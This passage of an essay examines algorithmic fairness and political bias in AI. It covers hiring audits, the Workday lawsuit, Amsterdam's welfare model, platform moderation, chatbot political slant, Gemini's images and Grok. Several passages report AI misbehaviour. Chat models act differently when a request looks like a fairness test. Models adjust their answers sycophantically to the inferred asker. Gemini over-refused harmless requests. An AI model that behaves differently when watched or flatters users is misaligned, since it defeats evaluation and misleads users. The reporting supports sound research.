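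The algorithm did predict cost well, and about equally well for both races. A reviewer who checked only whether a given score meant the same cost for everyone would have passed it. But the hospitals wanted to find sick people, and the algorithm was worse at that than it needed to be. Correcting it doesn't require the kind of racial threshold that Stefan Padfield objects to, and should also help white patients who are ill but rarely see a doctor. Perhaps the decision to look for this problem was progressive, but little else about the finding seems to be.

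### Older workers and people on benefits

Some of the alleged harms fall on groups with no obvious party affiliation, such as older workers. *Mobley v. Workday* alleges discrimination by race, sex, disability and age, and the age claim has advanced furthest. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claim continue, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law (HR Dive, 2026). AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, had backed that position, warning about "millions of older adults" looking for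 work (Law360, *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*).

No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse a class action and to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of those people, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. Workday also says applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not.

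The point about missing ages is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, but the comparison of employers is less persuasive. According to the plaintiffs' figures, reported in BIN 1230, applicants submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and received about 27 million offers. Rejection or silence is therefore the normal result everywhere, so a modest bias could exist without changing what a typical applicant experiences. The judge will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

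The evidence of harm is clearer for people on benefits. Between 2013 and 2015, under a Republican governor, Michigan's automated system accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 of the accusations the system had made on its own and found 93 per cent wrong. Australia's conservative government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people through a scheme known as Robodebt, which estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income by averaging their annual income. Neither system needed advanced AI, and the harm is clear without a theory of group fairness because both governments demanded money that people did not owe.

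### Why audits of hiring models disagree

Auditors usually test a hiring model by sending it identical CVs under different names. Economists have long tested human employers the same way. Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies and found that employers contacted applicants with typically white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with typically black names.

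Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that language models shared this preference. The models favoured white names in 85.1 per cent of tests and women's names in 11.1 per cent. Each test paired one of three models with one of nine occupations, so these percentages correspond to 23 and 3 of 27 tests. They don't mean that a white applicant beats a black one 85 per cent of the time.

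More recent audits have mostly found the opposite, a bias in favour of black and female candidates. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 chat models on 24,024 pairs of candidates, asking for a yes or no on each candidate. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured black names by between 0.4 and 3 points. Most of the later models also favoured women. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that instructions to avoid bias worked in simple tests but failed once the prompt contained realistic details, and that the resulting bias consistently favoured black and female candidates.

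The direction of bias can differ within one study. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same CV, yet some recommended paying her about 11% less.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, studied how much the form of the question matters. They sent five recent models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a reliable difference. Candidates gained slightly from being listed first, and this effect was at least as large as any the study measured for race or gender.

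| Audit | Models | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Match CVs to job descriptions | Mostly favoured white names, seldom women's |
| Karvonen and Marks | Several chat models | Assess candidates, with realistic details | Favoured black and female candidates |
| Gao and colleagues | 14 chat models, 2023 to 2026 | Say yes or no to each candidate | Oldest favoured white and male names; later ones neither, or the reverse |
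| *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* | Several chat models | Hire and set pay | Favoured women for hiring, men for pay |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 recent chat models | Rate, accept or rank | No reliable difference |

The studies most likely got opposite results because they tested different kinds of model. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers and uses these to measure how close a CV is to a job description. Its makers train it to find similar documents, and its associations between names and occupations can directly affect the ranking. Chat models go through post-training, which commonly teaches them to avoid prejudice. Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training first overcorrected the old bias and later brought the models closer to neutrality. Their evidence fits this explanation but can't prove it, because they tested only one model from before 2024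 and did not vary the training.

An auditor also has to decide whether to compare names that appear equally often in the text models learn from or to let white names be more common, as they are in the population. Wilson and Caliskan report that changing this choice can reverse which race is favoured in most tests. Their abstract presents the 85.1 per cent as a main result but mentions this large caveat only as an "impact" of name frequency.

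Models may also behave better when a request looks like a test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models identical applications under four names. The models ranked all four equal every time and, when asked about the request, usually described it as a fairness test. The researchers got usable rankings only by hiding the names among applications of varying quality. They used just 12 basic profiles for each field, while Gao and colleagues used 6,006 real job postings. An average over five models can also hide a small preference in one of them.

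Some audits that seem to find prejudice measure something else. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had models play job seekers and score their interest in a job. Black personas gave the lowest scores when the advertisement used exclusionary wording. These scores may be a reasonable guess about how such wording puts people off, but they don't show that a model would reject a black applicant.

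Preferring black or female candidates is still discrimination. American employment law also protects white and male applicants, and in *Ames v. Ohio* (2025) the Supreme Court unanimously held that they face no higher burden of proof. An employer can't assume that a model is legally safe just because it favors groups that have historically faced discrimination.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

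Amsterdam followed the field's advice in building a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The city gave its code and detailed results to journalists at Lighthouse Reports, who describe the outcome in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding a real problem. The model learned from past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, none of them explicitly gender or ethnicity.

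In the first trial, which had no consequences for applicants, the model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. The measures of fairness conflicted, as they had for COMPAS. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model flagged 44 per cent of the non-Dutch and 26 per cent of the Dutch. But 40 per cent of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistakes, compared with 33 per cent of those on non-Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the share of each group's applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because an investigation can involve demands for bank statements and home visits.

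To do so, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had deserved investigation, it gave Western ones more weight and non-Western ones less, and it did the reverse among applicants who had not. This removed most of the gap on the trial data. From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all new applications. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding real problems. The city abandoned it that November.

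Lighthouse Reports could not establish why the bias reversed. A threshold set too low explains why too many people were flagged, but not why some groups were flagged more than others. The correction may have gone too far, or the new applicants may have differed from the old ones. The city corrected only for nationality and did not address other gaps. Caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men, and had apparently treated non-Dutch applicants slightly better than Dutch ones. The statistician Andrew Gelman argued in a blog post, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, that such projects should aim at better outcomes overall, and warned against using a word like "fairness" for measures that contradict one another.

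### Does the field look in only one direction?

Critics can cite Amsterdam as a good example of selective attention. The city looked hardest for the bias it expected, and it measured that bias soundly. A whole field could also produce sound measurements while looking hardest for the biases it expects.

There is no good count of how often fairness researchers test for bias against men, white people or conservatives, or how often they leave such results unpublished. Individual papers show only that their conferences accept some unwelcome findings. In 2021 FAccT published an audit of the hiring company pymetrics that found its software passed the four-fifths test. The company had paid for the audit and its employees were among the authors, so hostility to industry is unlikely to explain why the conference accepted it. AIES published Wilson and Caliskan's result, which was in the expected direction.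 Several of the opposite results came from outside the fairness field. Gao and his colleagues work in a finance department, and Samuel Marks works at Anthropic. These researchers called a preference for black candidates a bias, and Karvonen and Marks built a method that reduced it to below 2.5 per cent in every test.

Politics would do more damage if it affected the analysis as well as the choice of topic, and the most direct evidence that it can comes from research on immigration. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used an experiment in which 158 researchers in 71 teams first stated their views on immigration policy. They were then all given the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. The teams produced 1,253 estimates.

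Anti-immigration teams found a statistically significant fall in support in 11.9 per cent of their estimates, compared with 2.8 per cent for pro-immigration teams. The average estimates barely differed, at −0.019 for anti-immigration teams and 0.014 for pro-immigration teams. After adjusting for the researchers' disciplines and experience, Borjas and Breznau put the gap at 0.085, enough to move an estimate from the 16th to the 63rd percentile. Five choices about method accounted for about two-thirds of that gap. Other participants reviewed the methods without knowing whose they were, and gave lower marks to both pro- and anti-immigration teams than to moderate ones.

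The result is now in dispute. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but found that Borjas and Breznau's coding of disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis. With those teams included, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* adds that the critics ran 84 versions of the analysis and found no significant effect in 81. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that they made a coding error and stand by their conclusion. Because the effect depends so much on a few teams, it is weak evidence about immigration research and even weaker evidence about AI ethics.

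The experiment's less disputed finding is that competent people can get different answers from the same data. Hiring audits leave researchers with similar choices, such as how to match names. Researchers can limit this problem by choosing their main test before collecting data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did. They also caught their own mistake. When they reworded their instructions, black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower. They then noticed that the two groups had been attached to different applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

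## Whether moderation and chatbots lean left, and why

After the 2020 presidential election, Twitter suspended far more of Donald Trump's supporters than Joe Biden's. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied 9,000 politically active users in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* reports that Twitter suspended Trump's supporters at 4.4 times the rate of Biden's. Critics of trust and safety teams are therefore right that suspensions fell more heavily on Trump's supporters, but those supporters also shared many more links to low-quality news sites.

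That comparison would mean little if liberal fact-checkers had decided which sites were low-quality, so the researchers also used ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people and from groups made up only of Republicans. By both sets of ratings, Trump's supporters shared more links to low-quality sites. Data from 16 countries between 2016 and 2023 showed similar patterns.

Suppose that 20 per cent of one party's users and 5 per cent of the other's break a rule, and that moderators suspend half the offenders in each party. They will suspend 10 per cent of the first group and 2.5 per cent of the second, a ratio of four to one, even if they don't know anyone's politics. Testing for bias would require comparing users who did the same thing, which outsiders can't easily do because Twitter did not publish its reason for each suspension. Mosleh and his colleagues show how unbiased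 rules could have produced the gap, but can't prove that the rules were unbiased.

More recent evidence comes from Community Notes on Musk's X. Volunteers propose corrections to posts, and X displays those supported by raters who usually disagree. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) found in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* that these raters flagged 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones. Professional fact-checkers played no part in these judgments, though volunteers still chose which posts to examine.

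A rule can favour one side even if moderators enforce it evenly. Chang, Druckman and colleagues (2025), in *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, analysed how more than 13 million Twitter users shared posts by members of Congress. The posts that liberals shared scored higher for toxicity on a standard classifier. A platform that penalised rudeness more than misinformation might therefore have penalised the left more. Companies also made errors that hurt the right. In October 2020 Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story based on Hunter Biden's laptop, and its chief executive later called that a mistake.

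Conservatives who reject disparate impact as a test of discrimination treat unequal suspensions as proof of discrimination, while many progressives who would question an employer about such a gap in hiring accept Twitter's explanation. Twitter's rule could be tested the way employment law tests an employer's, by asking whether it served its purpose and whether a narrower rule would have worked as well.

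### The "censorship-industrial complex"

In March 2023, the journalist Michael Shellenberger made the broader charge to the House of Representatives that a "censorship-industrial complex" of federal agencies, universities, non-profit groups and platforms worked together to suppress lawful speech. The House Judiciary Committee, led by the Republican Jim Jordan, obtained thousands of internal documents from the platforms.

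The best evidence of outside pressure concerned Facebook. White House officials pressed the company for months in 2021 over posts about COVID-19, including jokes. That July, Facebook's head of global affairs asked colleagues why the company had removed claims that the virus was man-made. One answered that the company had been under pressure from the administration and others, and shouldn't have done it. Mark Zuckerberg wrote to Jordan in August 2024 that the pressure was wrong, but that the decisions had been Facebook's own. These documents support Andreessen's account of outside pressure, but it came mostly from government officials worried about vaccines, not from researchers who study biased algorithms.

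In December 2024 the committee extended the charge to AI in a report that relied largely on published policies, such as Biden's instructions on equity, and on federal grants for tools to detect misinformation. The policies and grants show what officials wanted from AI, but the report contained nothing as direct as the Facebook emails, such as a message in which an official told a company how its chatbot should answer. In March 2025 Jordan asked 16 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for their communications with the Biden administration.

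In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court did not decide whether federal officials had broken the law by pressing platforms to remove posts. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users had sought an order to stop the pressure. The Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because they had not linked particular officials' pressure closely enough to restrictions on their own posts. The platforms had started moderating such posts before much of the pressure began. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that at least one user had shown enough to have standing and that the officials' conduct was coercive. A month earlier, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the Court had unanimously confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech, but it has yet to decide whether emails like the White House's count as coercion.

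Trust and safety professionals reply that platforms could refuse the government's requests. The Election Integrity Partnership, a research coalition that Jordan's committee accused of helping the government to censor, reported that platforms acted on 35 per cent of the links it flagged in 2020. Platforms mostly added labels, and removed 13 per cent of all the links it flagged. Anika Collier Navaroli, a former Twitter policy official, testified that Trump's White House had also asked Twitter to delete a post in which the model Chrissy Teigen insulted the president. These replies are good evidence that the government did not run the platforms' moderation. They are less reassuring about the pressure on Facebook, since a company that fears regulation may find it hard to refuse the White House.

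### How current chatbots answer

A chatbot's developer is more responsible for its political content than a platform is for its users' posts. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) describes a Washington Post test of six models in June 2026. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers. The figure was 70 per cent for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, 43 for Claude Opus 4.8, 40 for Grok 4.3 and 7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Even Arya, which the right-wing site Gab advertises as built on "conservative principles", gave only left-leaning arguments in 50 per cent of its answers.

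The Post had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a critic repeated the test on two of the models. The critic got similar results using the Post's method, then ran the test again with fewer restrictions.

| Answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
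| Without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Without the instructions or fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, which most Republicans also oppose. Much of the Post's result therefore came from its method. But a chatbot can mention both sides and still favour one. When the critic had other AI models judge framing and conclusions as well, they rated 67 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, though only about 10 per cent solidly left, and 81 per cent of Claude's answers even-handed.

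Tests with more realistic conversations also find differences between companies' models. In *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), eight models played characters in 20 political dilemmas, and other models scored them from −100 (conservative) to +100 (liberal). Seven scored between 25 and 39. Grok scored −8, which was not significantly different from zero. However, the scoring models gave a deliberately balanced answer about +15, so zero was not a reliable centre.

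A chatbot's answers can also depend on the user's politics, and a single score for each model would hide most of this variation. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed randomly assigned political views before asking a question. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with whichever side the user was on, and Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost never with anyone else, though it did not adopt their views. Grok 4.3 agreed with conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers.

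Consistent ratings can also be hard to interpret. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked versions of Claude, Gemini and Mistral's chatbot to rate the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5. Obama's actions averaged +2.65 and Biden's +2.04, while Trump's averaged −0.67 in his first term and −2.95 in his second. Without an independent measure of the actions' effects, nobody can say how much of the gap is bias. Claude had also helped choose the actions.

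### Three ways to measure slant

Questionnaires are the oldest method of measuring chatbots' political leanings. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 24 chatbots 11 political tests, repeating each test ten times per chatbot. Nearly all the tests placed most of the chatbots left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most of them as moderate.

These tests make a model choose from a fixed list of answers, which users seldom do. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, found that models answered differently when they could answer freely, and that rewording a question could change the result. Rozado accepted that the fixed choices were a problem but rejected the comparison to a spinning arrow, because his results kept leaning the same way. Both may be right, because in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in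 Practice* (2026), 66 models consistently sided with Switzerland's left-wing parties on the abstract principles in a voter questionnaire but moved towards the centre parties on real referendum proposals.

Models may also adjust their answers to suit the tester. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. When the asker was unidentified, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican", the range fell to 14 to 43 per cent. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it only to 85 to 93 per cent. When asked which answer the unidentified questioner wanted to hear, the models usually picked the Democratic one. The default lean is real, but some of it may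 be sycophancy towards a questioner presumed to be an academic.

A second method is to ask the public. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall collected 180,126 judgments from 10,007 Americans on answers from 24 models. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of 30 questions. According to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison 2025), OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and the models from Musk's xAI had the second largest. The main weakness of this method is that people may mistake an unwelcome fact for slant. The researchers think this explains little of their result, because most of their questions were about values. The answers also seemed less slanted when the models were told to be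 neutral.

The companies' own tests produce the most flattering numbers. In October 2025 OpenAI tested its models on about 500 questions worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's actual replies showed political bias, but that is a percentage of all replies, most of which have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's test, published that November, asked models for matching work from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and one against it. eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* lists the scores for even-handedness: 97 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 and 94 for two Claude models, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. But a model could write both essays equally well and still take the left's side when a user asks a neutral question. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Brookings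 think tank, also criticises the companies' tests as opaque and calls for a shared standard that outsiders could check.

### Where the lean comes from

If the lean comes from training text, a model should show it before post-training. The five models Rozado tested without post-training scored near the centre, but random answers did too, and 42 per cent of the models' replies were unusable. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) again found such models near the centre on questionnaires, but found them very mildly left-leaning using three other methods. In *PoliticsBench*, Alibaba's Qwen scored 25.7 before instruction training and 26.1 after it. This suggests that the training text supplied most of Qwen's lean, although the comparison covers only one pair of models.

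Other evidence points to post-training. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues found in 2023 that the answers of OpenAI's models moved closer to the opinions of liberal and highly educated Americans after training on human feedback. The raters who rank a model's answers may reward views they share, but companies rarely publish their raters' politics, so outsiders can't test this. The lean could also arise without partisan raters. The critic of the Post's test cites a 2024 study by Suyash Fulay and colleagues, in which models trained only to score true statements above false ones still developed a modest left lean.

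Written rules probably don't cause the lean directly, since OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules that call for balance on contested political questions. AI ethics could still contribute indirectly. The same critic suggests that training models to avoid bigotry also teaches them to avoid ordinary conservative positions, because the two often appear together in online text. This is the most plausible way the field's work could slant a chatbot, but it is still a guess. A company could test it by training two copies of a model, one with the examples about bigotry and one without.

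The left lean of DeepSeek and Arya is also evidence against blaming ethics teams in California. Some models may have inherited ChatGPT's lean because their developers trained them on its answers, though Rozado doubted that this could explain every case. He also showed that developers can change a model's lean. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on about 32,000 passages, many from conservative magazines and books, moved it to the right. If developers can reduce a lean this easily, they bear some responsibility for leaving it in place, whatever caused it.

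### Gemini's pictures

Google's Gemini is the clearest case of a fairness measure distorting a product. In February 2024, users asked its image generator for German soldiers from 1943, and it drew a black man and an Asian woman in Nazi-style uniforms. It also drew black and Native American Founding Fathers and a female pope. It refused some users' requests for a white couple but fulfilled requests for black couples. On 22 February, Google stopped the tool from making pictures of people.

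The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Musk, Andreessen and other critics saw a company rewriting history to suit its politics. The refusals are better evidence for their view than the images of soldiers, because declining to draw white people is unequal treatment by race whatever the motive.

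Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's ethical AI team with Gebru until the company fired her in 2021, replied in *Time* that ethics was not to blame. She argued that good practice begins with listing who will use a system and for what, including unintended uses. A team that had done this would have separated requests for historical scenes from requests for, say, a picture of a doctor. Her explanation of the engineering failure is convincing, but it doesn't fully absolve the field, because fairness researchers had helped persuade companies that pictures of only white doctors were a problem, and Google then applied a crude remedy.

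Fairness researchers have since studied this kind of mistake. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models treat groups differently when they should, and only then. For instance, a model should say that a religious role may be open only to members of that religion. Models that did well on older fairness tests often failed this one, and some standard methods for reducing bias made them do worse on it. The older tests had given higher scores to models that ignored group differences, even factual ones.

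### Grok and the pursuit of truth

Musk offered xAI's Grok as a truth-seeking alternative, but its record includes some of the clearest known cases of political interference in a chatbot. In February 2025 users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, which xAI blamed on an employee. In May Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler on X. The company apologised and blamed new instructions, including one not to fear offending the politically correct. Soon afterwards, according to the Brookings researchers, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to "fix" it in the morning, and the next version named low fertility.

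These interventions have not made Grok consistently conservative. The Post found that it gave more right-leaning answers than any rival, though it still leaned left more often than right. On transgender rights it took only the right-leaning side, which The Decoder noted was Musk's position. Timoneda found that Grok 4.3 leaned significantly further right than Grok 3, because its answers on abortion no longer matched those of liberals.

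Musk's company also runs Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia that Grok writes. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) compared its biographies of 1,614 politicians with Wikipedia's in November. On average, Grokipedia moved Republicans' biographies to the right but didn't move Democrats'. Wikipedia isn't perfectly neutral, so the comparison can't show which is more accurate. The result still weakens the idea that removing "woke" influence leaves only the truth.

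### The government's test of neutrality

Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025 sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

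The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (memo M-26-04, 2025) turned these principles into purchasing rules. Sellers must provide their acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test results, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can ask for more, including the model's standing instructions, its content filters, the results of political bias tests, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

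The Department of Energy applied the memo in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), issued in May. Its standard contract clause requires sellers to test for ideological and demographic bias, correct it at their own expense and check again every year. If they fail, the department can withhold payment or end the contract. The clause doesn't yet cover the contracts under which outside organisations manage the department's laboratories.

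The executive order forbids developers from "intentionally" encoding a partisan judgment. The Energy Department's clause also bars models that "systematically favor or disfavor" any viewpoint by default, even unintentionally. The administration opposes judging employers by unequal results, but it has adopted something close to that standard for chatbots.

Somebody must then decide what counts as a neutral result. Andrew Hall objected in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration had not defined ideological bias, given companies a test for it, or said what would keep the policy from becoming state censorship. The order's own examples are not neutral either. The Brookings researchers point out that it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among its ideological concepts. A model that reported the experiments in which employers favoured applicants with white-sounding names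 would be seeking the truth, yet an official could call its answer ideological.

The order's defenders can fairly reply that the government is only a customer and that companies can still sell the public whatever they like. The memo mainly requests documents and sets no required score. But retraining a model to keep a federal contract could also change its answers for other users, who would have no easy way to know why.
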